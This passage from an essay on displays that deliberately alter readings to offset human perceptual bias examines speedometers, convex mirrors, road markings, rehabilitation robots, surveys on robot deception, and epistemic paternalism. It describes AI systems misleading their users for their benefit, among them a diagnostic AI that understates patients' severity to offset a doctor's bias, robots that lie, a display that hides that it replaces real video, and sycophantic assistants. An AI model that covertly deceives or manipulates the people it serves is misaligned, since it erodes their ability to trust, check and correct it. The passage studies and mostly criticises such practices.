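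People can instead be taught to correct their own bias. Practice with prisms removed more than nine-tenths of the first throw's error in 120 throws, which would be hard to beat with any display. It worked so well because the error was large, constant and visible after every throw. The hour of feedback with curved mirrors achieved less, and Flannagan and colleagues did not establish whether longer experience would complete the adaptation or which kind of training works best.

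How long the benefit lasts is less certain. The thrower's adjustment faded within 90 throws of ordinary practice, as it should have once it was no longer right. But someone who drives a robot through a distorting camera once a month may have to relearn the correction each time. The most hopeful evidence for lasting adaptation is that De Vos's drivers who were used to evenly curved mirrors did compensate. They weren't trainees, though, and they may have differed from the other drivers in other ways.

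Training can also teach people to use an extra signal. Wögerbauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned that a band of light around a car's windscreen meant the car was accelerating, and their estimates of its arrival improved. The signal is true and meant to be explained, so nobody has to keep it secret. They still prefer changing the car's size, because drivers respond to size without thinking but have to interpret a light.

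For chatbot users, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose boosting, psychologists' term for giving people simple habits they can use anywhere. Before acting on an answer, a person might ask for the strongest counterargument or, if the stakes are high, make one independent check. These habits take time, so a remote driver could use them when planning a route but not in the half second before a robot tips over.

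Training therefore suits errors that people make often and can see afterwards, while a display is more useful when mistakes are rare, serious or over too quickly to learn from. The two can also be combined. A flight simulator could start with the exaggerated indicator, show the pilot the true angle after each landing, and reduce the exaggeration only as fast as the pilot's own estimates improve.

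## Instruments in use that depart from the plain reading

The exaggeration in such a simulator would shrink as the pilot improved. Drivers everywhere use altered instruments in ordinary cars, but those alterations stay the same for years. Most of these instruments are altered to satisfy a law or to show a wider view, and only a few are altered to offset an error in human perception.

### Speedometers

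UNECE's *UN Regulation No 39* (2025), a vehicle rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, forbids a speedometer to show less than the true speed but lets it show more. If $V_1$ is the displayed speed and $V_2$ the true speed, both in km/h, the rule is

$$0 \le V_1 - V_2 \le 0.1\,V_2 + 4$$

At a true 100 km/h, the speedometer may therefore show anything from 100 to 114. For cars that can exceed 150 km/h, the approval test checks this at 40, 80 and 120 km/h. Cars coming off the production line are allowed another 2 km/h of error. Under the approval limits, a driver whose speedometer shows 100 could be travelling at anything from 87 to 100 km/h.

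The regulation gives no reason for the rule, but the British government came close to giving one in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2001). Lord Whitty said that in a car meeting the requirements, "a driver could not, therefore, inadvertently exceed speed restrictions". This is true only while the car still meets the requirements. The test uses normal tyres at normal pressure. Larger tyres would carry the car further with each turn of the wheels, so the speedometer could read below the true speed. Whitty added that the government had no plans to introduce speedometer tests.

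Carmakers have their own reason to set speedometers high. Suppose a factory can only get them right to within 3% either way (an invented figure). If it aimed for the true speed, about half its cars would read too low and break the rule, so it has to aim at least 3% too high. Michael Regan, a road safety professor quoted in Fleet Auto News, says manufacturers typically aim for about 5%. The departure comes from random error in the instrument and a rule that is much stricter about low readings than high ones, not from how drivers perceive speed. ASE would not produce it, because its formula for continuous quantities penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. The same regulation allows the odometer, which records distance, to be wrong by up to 4% in either direction.

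The speedometer's margin is public knowledge. The Tasmanian Government, for example, tells motorists on its *Speedometer accuracy* page that since June 2006 new vehicles have had to show the actual speed or a faster one. But knowing the rule doesn't tell drivers how far off their own speedometer is. Someone who has heard about the typical 5% margin and holds the needle at 105 will travel at 100 in a typical car, but at 105 in a car whose speedometer is exact. A pilot who knows only that an indicator exaggerates has the same problem.

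A satellite navigation device shows a speed close to the true one. The New Zealand Herald warns that drivers who follow it instead of the speedometer are more likely to get caught speeding, because it has no built-in margin. Many drivers already have both displays, and those who work out the difference can drive faster by that amount, which removes the speedometer's margin.

If a speedometer reads 5% too high, a driver who trusts it and aims for 100 will do about 95. That is the most such a speedometer could slow anyone down. The real effect is hard to measure because the rule covers all new cars, so there is no similar group of drivers with exact speedometers for comparison.

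### Curved mirrors and cameras

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires a flat mirror on the driver's side of a car. On the passenger's side it allows a convex mirror, which makes cars look smaller and further away, if the mirror carries a warning. Under US federal regulations, the warning must read "Objects in Mirror Are Closer Than They Appear", in letters 4.8 to 6.4 millimetres high.

Ordinary optics gives the size of the effect. If $f$ is half the mirror's radius of curvature, $e$ is the distance from the driver's eye to the mirror and $d$ is the distance from the mirror to the car behind, then

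$$\frac{\text{apparent size in the convex mirror}}{\text{apparent size in a flat mirror}} = \frac{f\,(e+d)}{e\,(d+f) + d f}$$

In a convex mirror with a radius of curvature of 1.4 metres, placed 1.2 metres from the driver's eye, a car 20 metres behind the mirror looks 38% as large as it would in a flat mirror. That is how large a car 54 metres behind would look in a flat mirror. If the convex mirror were only 0.7 metres from the eye, the same car would look like one 40 metres behind. The right correction therefore depends on where the driver sits as well as on the mirror, so a manufacturer couldn't print one number that suited every driver.

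Drivers don't judge distance by size alone. In the experiments on adaptation to curved mirrors, their errors shrank with feedback or, in one real setting, there was no average error. A mirror that corrected the full optical effect would probably make many drivers think cars were closer than they were.

The US regulator has continued to allow convex mirrors despite complaints. Jones (1989), then its chief counsel, answered a letter from the congressman Leon Panetta, whose constituent objected that these mirrors make objects seem further away than they are. In 2006 the regulator turned down a petition to require flat passenger-side mirrors on certain vehicles with tow hitches. Manufacturers could still choose either kind, according to a summary on GlobalSpec.

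Convex mirrors could make driving safer even if people misjudge distances in them. Their wider view can prevent a crash with a car that a flat mirror would not have shown, while a misjudged gap can cause one. Experiments on distance capture only the second effect, whereas crash records include both. Comparing crashes on the two sides of American cars wouldn't be enough, because drivers sit closer to one mirror than the other and may change lanes more often in one direction. A fairer comparison would use the same side of similar cars, some with flat mirrors and some with convex ones.

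A camera and screen give the designer more freedom, as with the swelling car in Wögerbauer and colleagues' experiment. But the camera's position also affects how far away things look. Suppose light from the car behind travels 4 metres further to reach the driver's eye by way of a flat door mirror than to reach a camera on the rear bumper. When that car is 4 metres from the camera, it appears twice as large from the camera's position as it does in the mirror. At 40 metres it appears only 10% larger. No single magnification would make the screen match the mirror at both distances, so a driver who switches between them has to relearn what a safe gap looks like.

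### Road markings that make drivers feel faster

Some highway agencies paint bars across a lane, or along its edges, on the approach to a bend or a village, often with the gaps between bars getting shorter. At a steady 25 metres per second, a driver passes two and a half bars a second when they are 10 metres apart and five a second when they are 5 metres apart, and so may feel that the car is speeding up.

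Katz (2004), in *Pavement Markings for Speed Reduction*, describes the aim as making drivers feel that they are going faster than they are. That would give drivers a false belief, unless they had been underestimating their speed. Katz cites reasons why they might, such as quiet cars, smooth roads and high seats, which weaken the sense of speed. The trials that follow measured how fast people drove but not how fast they thought they were going, so they can't show whether the markings corrected a misjudgment of speed or caused one.

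Katz tested bars along the lane edges at one site each in New York, Mississippi and Texas. Speeds fell overall, but they fell more on the major roads in New York and Mississippi than on the local road in Texas. This may be because people who drive a local road every day already know how fast they can take the bend. Vehicles more than four seconds behind the one in front also slowed, so they weren't just stuck behind a cautious driver.

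The Federal Highway Administration's *Engineering Speed Management Countermeasures* (2014) collects results from many such trials. The changes in average speed range from a rise of 1 mph (1.6 km/h) to a fall of 11 mph, but most are falls of only a few mph. The largest fall, at a Spanish intersection, came from combining bars with raised road markers and guardrail reflectors. At village entrances in Iowa, speeds fell by 1 mph with bars alone and by 5 mph with bars and a sign showing drivers their speed. The sign, which shows a measurement, may have done more than the illusion, although the two results come from different villages. In a trial by the Virginia Transportation Research Council, average speeds rose at some points but fell by 3 to 10 mph at the start of the 45 mph zone at each end of a town.

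An illusion might wear off as drivers get used to it. For six sets of sites in the federal table, researchers measured speeds both soon after painting and later:

| Location | Early change in average speed | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, bends | 0 mph (1 week) | −1 mph (1 year) |
| Virginia, four-lane road | −3 mph (1 week) | −7 mph (3 months) |
| Virginia, bend | −2 mph (1 week) | −1 mph (3 months) |
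| Arizona, two-lane road | −2 mph (1 week) | −4 mph (3 months) |
| New Zealand, intersection | −1 mph (2 weeks) | −2 mph (6 months) |
| New Zealand, two-lane road | −1 mph (2 weeks) | −3 mph (6 months) |

The later reduction is larger in five of the six rows, so the effect shows little sign of wearing off within these periods. But each figure compares a road with its own past, and the weather, the traffic or police patrols may have changed in the meantime. At other Iowa village entrances, speeds were 1 mph lower than before after a month, but 1 mph higher than before after a year.

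The most dramatic result shows how unreliable such comparisons are. Katz reports that the mean speed on a motorway ramp in Wisconsin fell from 70 to 53 mph twenty months after V-shaped markings were added. The Federal Highway Administration gives those figures as the speed that 85% of drivers stayed below, and says the mean fell from 64 to 49. Either fall would be very large for painted markings. Similar markings on a Texas ramp made no difference to the mean after one month or six, so something else at the Wisconsin site may explain much of the fall.

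It's also doubtful that the illusion causes drivers to slow down. NZTA's *Effectiveness of transverse road markings on reducing vehicle speeds* (2010) reports on 300-metre stretches of bars before two hazards on New Zealand highways. Speeds fell particularly where drivers entered the markings. A feeling of acceleration should build up along the bars, so slowing at the entrance looks more like a reaction to unusual paint. In a driving simulator, people slowed down no more for bars that got closer together than for evenly spaced ones, and fewer than 18% noticed that the gaps were shrinking. The bars may work mainly as a warning. If so, they are poor evidence that a designer can improve driving by distorting what people perceive.

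### Predicted positions on ships and aircraft

Cockpit screens and ships' electronic charts can draw a line from the vehicle's present position to its predicted position a minute or two later. This helps because people find it hard to judge where a slowly turning ship will end up, but the prediction can still be badly wrong. If a ship moves at 5 metres per second and turns by 30° a minute, a straight line drawn two minutes ahead ends about 300 metres from where the ship will be. A curved line that allows for the turn is more accurate as long as the rudder isn't moved.

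These displays show the prediction next to the present position, much like the black extension of the car in Musicant and colleagues' simulator. The operator can tell the two apart and see how accurate earlier predictions were. ASE's predicted video frame replaces the last real one, so the operator can do neither. The use of prediction lines therefore supports adding a labelled prediction more than it supports replacing the picture without telling the operator.

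### Software that misleads for the user's benefit

Software designers also mislead people on purpose. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) use "benevolent deception" for deception intended to benefit the user as well as the developer. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes several of their cases. When 1960s telephone switches occasionally misdirected a call, engineers let it go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. This kept the system simple to use and protected the telephone company's reputation, but it gave callers a false belief about their own dialling.

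Another case, which the magazine reports only as a rumour, is closer to an optimised display. Coinstar machines, which count loose change, supposedly take longer than they need to because customers distrust a quick count. If so, the delay gives a false impression of extra work but leads people to believe, correctly, that the count is right.

Rehabilitation robots provide better evidence, because researchers have measured the effects of the deception. Some patients do less than they could because they expect a movement to be too hard. A robot can show them less force than they are exerting, so that they push harder to reach the target. *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* (Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky, 2007) summarises the group's earlier experiments, in which people exerted more force and moved further without noticing the distortion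 or feeling that they were trying harder. Stroke and brain-injury patients who trained this way showed long-term gains in strength and range of movement.

The patient ends up with a less accurate belief about today's push but possibly a more accurate one about what they can do. ASE would account only for the quantities the designer had included in the state. If the state included only the force of the current push, ASE would show the true force to anyone who read the screen correctly.

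Matsuoka and colleagues then tried a different distortion on 51 people without disabilities. Participants followed a moving line on a screen with a thumb and, in most groups, an index finger as well. In some blocks of trials, the software showed a finger's errors as 20% larger than they were. In one group, exaggerating the thumb's errors made the thumb improve more, and the index finger less, than in people who saw true feedback. Overall learning was no faster. The exaggeration seems to have shifted people's attention from the index finger to the thumb. A tilt indicator could have the same effect if it drew a pilot's eyes away from the altitude.

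The robots' method also depends on keeping each distortion too small to notice, which limits how large a bias a hidden correction can offset. A pilot who perceives 70% of the tilt needs an indicator that exaggerates it by 43%, and they might well notice the exaggeration if they could compare the indicator with the horizon.

Adar has collected hundreds of examples of deceptive design, enough to show that the practice is common but not how often it works. Deceptions that nobody discovers may never enter the collection, and products that fail may disappear before anyone writes about them.

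### When the alteration differs from person to person

Apart from the rehabilitation robots, which can adjust to a patient, these devices show everyone the same thing. A car's speedometer shows the same speed whoever is driving, and everybody on a road sees the same bars. People can therefore learn the alteration, and a regulator can test one car and approve the whole type. A display that adapts to each person would lose both advantages.

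The difficulty is clearest when two people share a screen. An exaggeration that suits a pilot who perceives 70% of the tilt would give a co-pilot who perceives 90% a less accurate estimate than a plain display would. Separate screens would solve this, but when the craft leaned by 10°, one pilot would read 14.3° and the other 11.1°. If they swapped seats without updating the software, each would get the other's correction.

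Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, imagine a case in which such a mix-up could hurt a third party. A doctor who enjoys performing interesting operations tends to judge patients to be sicker than they are. A diagnostic AI that learns from the accuracy of the final diagnosis will report her patients as less sick than they are, to offset her upward adjustment. If the AI estimates severity at 70 out of 100 and she usually adds 20, it will show her 50. If a colleague without this habit takes over at the end of the shift and reads that 50, the patient may not get the operation.

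Swaminathan and Danks argue, without an experiment, that a person who discovers the compensation may disregard the system altogether or find ways to manipulate it. That person might feel singled out on learning that the machine has been altering the figures for them in particular. An ordinary speedometer doesn't pose the same risk, because all speedometers read high, whoever is driving.

Accident investigators would also need more information. They can find out what a driver saw on an ordinary speedometer by testing the same model of car. With a personalised tilt indicator, they could not tell from a photograph of the screen showing 14.3° whether the craft was leaning by 14.3° or by 10°. The software would have to record the sensor reading, the displayed value, the assumed viewer, and the user model in use at that moment. Even then, investigators would not know what the pilot believed, since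 the user model is only a guess about that.

A regulator could limit a personalised display without approving every user model by following the speedometer rule, which fixes the permitted error and leaves the exact setting to the manufacturer. Under the same formula, a tilt indicator could show no less than the true angle and no more than 10% plus 4° above it. For a craft leaning by 10°, the indicator could show up to 15°, enough for the pilot who perceives 70% of the angle shown. At 30°, this pilot would need to see 42.9° but would get at most 37°, and would believe the tilt was 26° instead of the 21° they would perceive on a plain display. The limit would prevent full correction at steep angles, but an investigator with only a photograph of the screen could work out the range in which the true tilt lay.

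## What people say they would accept

A legal limit could make an exaggerated tilt indicator safer, but pilots still might not want one. Researchers have mostly asked people about robots whose lies leave someone with a false belief. An exaggerated indicator also shows something false, but it is meant to give the pilot a true belief, so these surveys apply to optimised displays only indirectly.

### A lie, a hidden camera and a pretended ache

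Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 online participants one of three short stories. In the story closest to an altered display, a home-care robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and has forgotten that her husband is dead. When she asks when he will be home, the robot lies about the outside world by telling her he will be back soon. In another story, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest, which conceals something the robot can do. In the third, a robot in a shop complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, although it can't feel anything.

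Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether the behaviour was deceptive at all.

| Robot's behaviour | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about Maria's husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secretly films a guest | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Pretends it will be sore | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

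People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the pretended soreness, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretence. When asked how they would justify the lie, 98 of 169 people mentioned sparing Maria's feelings or preventing harm, and only 10 said that nothing could justify it. In contrast, 58 of 161 people said that nothing could justify the secret filming.

Not everyone approved of the lie. The ratings had a standard deviation of 59 points, and if they had followed a bell curve, about a third of people would have disapproved. The study used only one story for each kind of deception, so people may have been reacting to dementia or to hidden cameras in general rather than to the deception. When Rosero and colleagues asked people what behaviour they had been judging, only 110 of the 169 explicitly named the lie.

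An altered display resembles the lie to Maria, since both misstate a fact for the person's benefit. But Maria can't retain the truth, whereas a pilot can understand an explanation of the indicator. ASE also has to record how people steer to learn their biases. If it did this without telling them, the recording would be more like the secret filming, although steering data reveal much less than a video of someone's holiday.

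### Misleading a teammate

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked people to imagine searching a building for earthquake victims with a partner. The 147 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned a dollar each, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018). Of these, 49 imagined misleading a human partner, 50 judged a robot that misled its human partner, and 48 imagined misleading a robot.

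One question was about falsely telling the partner that an area was already clear so that the partner would search elsewhere. People split into two groups, for and against. Their answers depended little on who was misleading whom or whether the partner would find out.

People were more tolerant of a false explanation. The partner asks why the other searcher is taking a detour. The true answer involves several piles of rubble, so it is quicker to say, falsely, that one door is blocked. About 60% of those with a robot partner approved. Approval fell when people learned that the partner would find out the explanation was false, unless the partner was a robot.

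That 60% does not measure whether people would let a robot mislead them. With 48 people, its margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The group most relevant to displays judged a robot misleading a human. Taken together, its answers to all the questions were almost the same as those about a human misleading a human.

The most popular option was a true but simplified explanation. The searcher could say that two parts of the building weren't connected, although this wasn't how they had worked out the route. Of those with a human partner, 15% objected, and support was about ten points higher when a robot gave the explanation. This suggests that people would more readily accept a guide that selects what to mention, such as one true landmark, than one that gives a false reading.

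Participants had to say whether it was fine to provide "this untrue information" because it made the team perform better. Calling the information untrue probably lowered support, and promising a benefit probably raised it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati used the same wording for a case in which one searcher blocks the other's path and nobody says anything untrue.

A real robot can't guarantee that its lie will help. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book that discusses this survey, points out that the robot may have a faulty sensor or may have overlooked something. People might then be much more critical of a robot that chose to lie than of one that made an honest mistake. They could react the same way after an accident if an indicator had exaggerated a faulty reading.

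### When mistakes are dangerous

People are less willing to accept deception when a mistake could hurt someone. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 100 adults and 22 ethics experts about deceiving a frustrated older adult to keep them sorting pills, and about letting a frustrated child win at Connect Four.

When the older adult and the child had each made only one mistake, the difference between the adults' answers about the pills and the game fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). When the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, people were clearly less willing to allow deception about the pills than about the game. The experts answered according to five moral theories in turn, and in this worse case their answers showed the same difference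 under every theory except social justice theory. They answered "uncertain" 22% of the time about the pills and 38% of the time about the game, and Chen and colleagues left those answers out of the comparison.

In *What Should a Robot Do?*, Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) put similar cases to 82 online participants. In their explanations, 74% stressed truthfulness when a robot was helping an older adult to sort pills, and 70% did so when it was teaching a child to swim. For a game with an older adult, 39% thought the robot could always deceive and another 32% thought it depended on the situation. Participants were more divided about a game with a child who had just made a bad move: 52% opposed the robot losing on purpose if the child was frustrated, and 54% opposed it if the child was calm. With 82 people, neither figure is clearly different from half.

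This objection may not extend to optimised displays, even though flying and remote driving are dangerous too. The robot in the pill story deceives someone to keep their spirits up, at a risk to their safety, whereas an exaggerated tilt indicator gives up literal accuracy to make the flight safer. Some of the participants in the study by Rogers and colleagues objected to deception because it could be fatal, and they might accept the indicator if convinced that it prevented accidents. Others may simply want the truth when a lot is at stake, in which case they would object to the indicator too.

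### Open and hidden influence

Surveys on nudges compare visible and hidden influence. In *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013) tested whether people prefer nudges that work through conscious thought to nudges that work beneath it. *Do Europeans like nudges?* reports that the study surveyed 2,775 people, and *American attitudes toward nudges* reports that they found the conscious nudges more appealing.

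*Which nudges get support?* (2025) ranks four kinds of nudge, from the most to the least popular:

1. open nudges that make people think
2. open nudges that work automatically
3. hidden nudges that work automatically
4. hidden nudges that act on deliberate thought

An exaggerated tilt indicator that nobody had explained would probably belong in the third group. Explaining it would move it up to the second, but pilots who knew about the exaggeration might try to correct for it.

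A low rank doesn't necessarily mean that most people object. *Do Europeans like nudges?* cites a survey of 952 people in Sweden and the United States in which strong majorities supported a wide variety of nudges. However, nudges usually don't misstate facts, so someone who accepts a preselected option hasn't agreed to be shown a false reading.

Stating a nudge's purpose can make it more acceptable. FoodNavigator's *Big Brother is nudging you* (2024) describes a study in which a pre-filled shopping basket gained support when it was labelled "climate-friendly". Giving people more control didn't always help. Asking shoppers whether they wanted to make a donation for regional milk products, instead of requiring them to opt out, did not increase acceptance. A label such as "corrects for a common misreading of tilt" might therefore make an indicator more acceptable than an extra setting would,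 but nobody in these studies tested such a label.

Many people want to be told when AI is used, even for routine tasks. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of US adults in which 72% said patients should be told when AI takes notes during an appointment, 64% when it is used for prescription refills, and 56% when it is used to schedule an appointment. People who want to know that AI booked their appointment would probably also want to know that it had changed a reading on their screen.

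### People who met the deception themselves

Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, tested something closer to an altered instrument. An EHMI (external human–machine interface) is a display on the outside of a car for other road users. In a virtual-reality simulator, 24 licensed drivers in their twenties turned left across the path of a self-driving car. A red arrow on the car meant that it planned to go first, and a green arrow that it would yield.

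The car could sometimes improve safety by showing the wrong arrow. If it meant to go first but showed green, a driver who planned to wait anyway would brake harder, leaving a longer gap between the two vehicles. This works by misleading the driver about what the car will do, which an optimised display is supposed to avoid.

Liu and colleagues warned half the drivers that the arrows might be false. Everyone then drove both with arrows that were always true and with arrows that could mislead, and rated their trust in the display out of 10.

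| Arrows | Drivers without a warning | Drivers with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Sometimes false | 8.1 | 4.6 |

The warning lowered trust by about three points even when every arrow was true. The two vehicles also took longer to get through the junction than they did with no arrows. But distrust had a benefit, because when the arrows were always true, drivers who had been warned left a longer gap than those who hadn't.

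The unwarned drivers' ratings don't show that they would tolerate deception, because they may not have experienced much of it. According to Liu and colleagues' model, a false signal would have worked in only 40 of 484 recorded encounters between real vehicles. The warning was also harsh, because it told drivers that the arrows might be false, whereas a pilot could learn why an indicator exaggerates and by how much.

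Even when people like a misleading machine, they may not think it is right or safe. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) studied a robot that teased people while handing them something, as Turkish ice cream sellers do. People enjoyed the teasing, but it lowered their ratings of the robot's reliability, ethics and safety. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that users of language models became more cautious after meeting deceptive information, but trusted the technology more when they saw advantages in using it.

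People can also give high ratings to answers that serve them badly. In an experiment with hypothetical situations, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering answers raised ratings of quality and moral trust by about 0.6 points each when the assistant didn't seem human-like. The flattery also made people more certain that they were in the right and less willing to repair the damage. So a high rating is weak evidence that a machine has left someone better informed.

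### What the 2020 players were rating

Participants in Reddy and colleagues' study used altered displays and rated them favourably. In the navigation game, where the assistant chose among true messages, they rated helpfulness. In Lunar Lander, where the indicator showed a false angle, they rated how well they could tell that the craft was tilted, not helpfulness.

The driving game shows why such ratings are hard to interpret. With predicted pictures, players' agreement that they could keep the car on the road rose from 1.67 to 3.75 out of 7. Their agreement that the picture was sometimes delayed fell from 6.83 to 4.25, although the video still reached the assistant just as late. Some players may have thought the connection had improved.

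Reddy and colleagues say they gave players the rules and some practice, but don't mention telling them, before or afterwards, that the assistant altered the display. If the players didn't know, their ratings show that they liked the result but don't show whether they accepted the method. The experimenters could have explained the alteration at the end and asked the players whether they wanted to keep it.

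### Asking about the indicator itself

A survey could describe the same tilt indicator differently to three groups. The first would read that it shows a false angle, the second that it leans further than the craft, and the third that it adjusts the angle so that the pilot reads it correctly. Large differences in approval would mean that people were responding mostly to the wording. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% approval would take nearly 400 people per group, about eight times as many as Chakraborti and Kambhampati had.

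Studies of what people would accept should include some people who would depend on such a display. The researchers who asked about deceptive robots did not set out to recruit pilots, remote drivers or blind travellers. An online worker who imagines searching a collapsed building has nothing to lose if the robot's lie turns out badly, and has little idea how often a plain instrument misleads its user.

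Observing what people choose would be better still. Experimenters could let pilots fly with both indicators, explain the difference, and give them a switch. Half the pilots would start with the exaggeration on and half with it off, because people often leave a setting as they find it. The number who ended up with it on would show how many accept the alteration once they know about it.

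## Is it right to correct a belief by altering the evidence?

It might be wrong to switch on the exaggerated indicator without asking pilots, even if most of them kept it once they understood it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this kind of interference epistemic paternalism in a 1991 article on how courts, schools and the media control what people see and hear. The term means controlling the evidence a person receives, without consulting them, so that their beliefs become more accurate.

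### The case for correcting people

Goldman's main example is the American courtroom. Jurors reach the verdict themselves, but judges keep some relevant evidence from them, such as a defendant's earlier convictions, because they expect jurors to give it too much weight. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman's remark that such rules protect jurors "from their own 'folly'", much as parents keep dangerous toys away from children.

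A display designer can make a similar argument. The exaggerated indicator gives the pilot a truer belief and leaves the steering to the pilot, whereas shared autonomy would take over some of it. If people choose best when they know the facts, the exaggerated display supports their agency. The plain display isn't neutral either, because a designer who knows the pilot's bias knows that display will leave the pilot with a false belief.

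Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, gives a reason not to wait for pilots' permission before correcting their beliefs. People overrate their own reasoning, so they can see why others should use aids but not why they should themselves. The pilots who most need the correction might therefore refuse it.

But the courtroom is a better precedent for selecting evidence than for rescaling it. A judge who excludes a conviction is choosing which true facts the jurors hear, as a guide does when it mentions one landmark and not another. The exaggerated indicator is more like a judge overstating the strength of a fingerprint match because jurors underrate fingerprints, which no court would accept. Courts also publish their rules of evidence and let lawyers challenge rulings, whereas a pilot who has never heard of the user model can't challenge it.

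A hearing aid is a closer parallel. It makes some sounds louder than they are, by amounts an audiologist has fitted to the wearer's hearing, and nobody thinks it deceives the wearer. But the wearer asked for it, knows roughly what it does and can take it out. The comparison therefore supports an indicator that a pilot has agreed to much more strongly than one that somebody switched on in secret.

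### Who judges what is accurate

According to *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, a discussion of Goldman's idea, the person who controls the evidence puts their own judgment in place of the audience's. ASE does this literally, because its formula takes the assistant's belief as the target. That seems harmless when the belief is about an angle anyone can measure, but it is more troubling when the belief is about how sick a patient is and the doctor may know better.

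Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that for the foreseeable future we shouldn't approve of AI systems acting paternalistically. One of his examples is a system that hides evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. He argues that distinguishing kind corrections from malicious ones takes controversial judgments about what is rational to believe and what is good for people, so developers or regulators would end up promoting their own beliefs and values.

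Tarsney adds that where these judgments aren't controversial, paternalism is generally unnecessary. The tilt indicator looks like an exception, because nobody disputes how far the craft is leaning, yet telling the pilot about their error may not remove it. Similarly, people who knew they were wearing prism goggles still missed the target. His argument is therefore weaker against correcting what people perceive than against correcting their opinions.

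It also matters whether the question is fixed. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, imagines overhearing a woman in a library who wants to read about the Vietnam War, and hiding an unreliable book before she reaches the shelf. This may help her, but people's interests change as they learn, and the book might have been a good start on a neighbouring subject she would have liked more. Simpson thinks the case for interfering without consulting the person is clearest when the question is fixed in advance, as in a trial.

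It is clear what a pilot needs to know to land level, but it may not be clear what a blind person walking to an exit wants to know. She might like to hear that she is passing a café, but a guide that mentions only the landmarks that best help her work out where she is may never tell her.

### Why a truer belief would justify interfering

In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks what justifies interfering with someone to improve their beliefs. One answer is that true beliefs make people better off, but this would also justify producing false beliefs that do the same, as when a patient feels better after taking a sugar pill. The other answer is that truth is valuable even when it doesn't benefit the person. Bullock finds it implausible that this could justify interfering with a competent adult.

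The tilt indicator is mainly there to prevent crashes, so its justification depends on making people better off. Suppose pilots landed most safely when they believed a 10° lean was 15°. The safety argument would then support exaggerating the tilt even more, and ASE's insistence on true beliefs would look arbitrary.

A designer could reply that accuracy limits what the display may do but isn't its purpose. Pilots use the same belief for many decisions, including some the designer never thought of, and they can check it against the horizon. They can't plan around errors someone else has chosen for their benefit. I think this is the better position, but it rests on long-run consequences, so strong evidence that a particular overstatement saved lives would count against it.

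Designers also have motives of their own. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, points out that a judge who excludes evidence mostly wants a just verdict and cares about the jurors' beliefs for that reason. Purely epistemic motives are rare. She describes Ahlstrom-Vij's condition that the epistemic and other reasons must both permit the interference. A company that wants drivers to stop its rented robot as often as possible could easily fail that condition.

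The same method can also serve interests other than the person's. Simpson compares information control with state censorship, which attracts people who want to abuse it once it is in place. Tarsney says that he trusts navigation apps so blindly that one could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants. A guide for blind walkers could do the same while naming only real landmarks, by choosing a route that passes certain shops.

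### What counts as consent

Pritchard raises the possibility of hypothetical consent, meaning that the person would have agreed if they had been consulted, informed, and fully rational. Most pilots would presumably agree to a display that worked. But the designer, who is already guessing how the pilot sees tilt, would also have to guess what the pilot wants.

Definitions of epistemic paternalism often include the condition that the person wasn't consulted. Jackson objects that someone could ask you, hear you refuse and go ahead anyway, which is surely still paternalism. She thinks the definition should require a lack of consent instead. She also notes that it is often unclear what a person has to consent to. A pilot who ticks a box for "display assistance" may have agreed to larger lettering but not to a false angle.

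Consent also affects whether the pilot's belief counts as knowledge. Pritchard argues that a paternalist should care about more than true belief, since knowledge may be more useful. A pilot needs the next reading to be right too, so reliability matters here, unlike in a familiar comparison he discusses, where a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. With a secretly exaggerated indicator, the pilot is right because two errors cancel out. If either error changes, the pilot's estimate will be wrong and the pilot won't know why.

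The pilot also couldn't defend the belief. Guingrich and colleagues treat a belief as a stance the believer must answer for, and they point out that people can feel autonomous while depending on a machine for what they believe. If an investigator asked this pilot why they thought the craft was leaning by 10°, they would answer, falsely, that the indicator was leaning by 10°. A pilot who knew about the correction could give a true answer.

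### Is it deception?

The exaggerated indicator corrects one belief and falsifies another. For a pilot who perceives 70% of the angle shown, when the craft leans by 10°:

| What the pilot believes about | Plain indicator | Exaggerated indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The angle of the indicator | 7° (really 10°) | 10° (really 14.3°) |
| Whether the indicator matches the craft | It does (true) | It does (false) |
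| The angle of the craft | 7° (really 10°) | 10° (true) |

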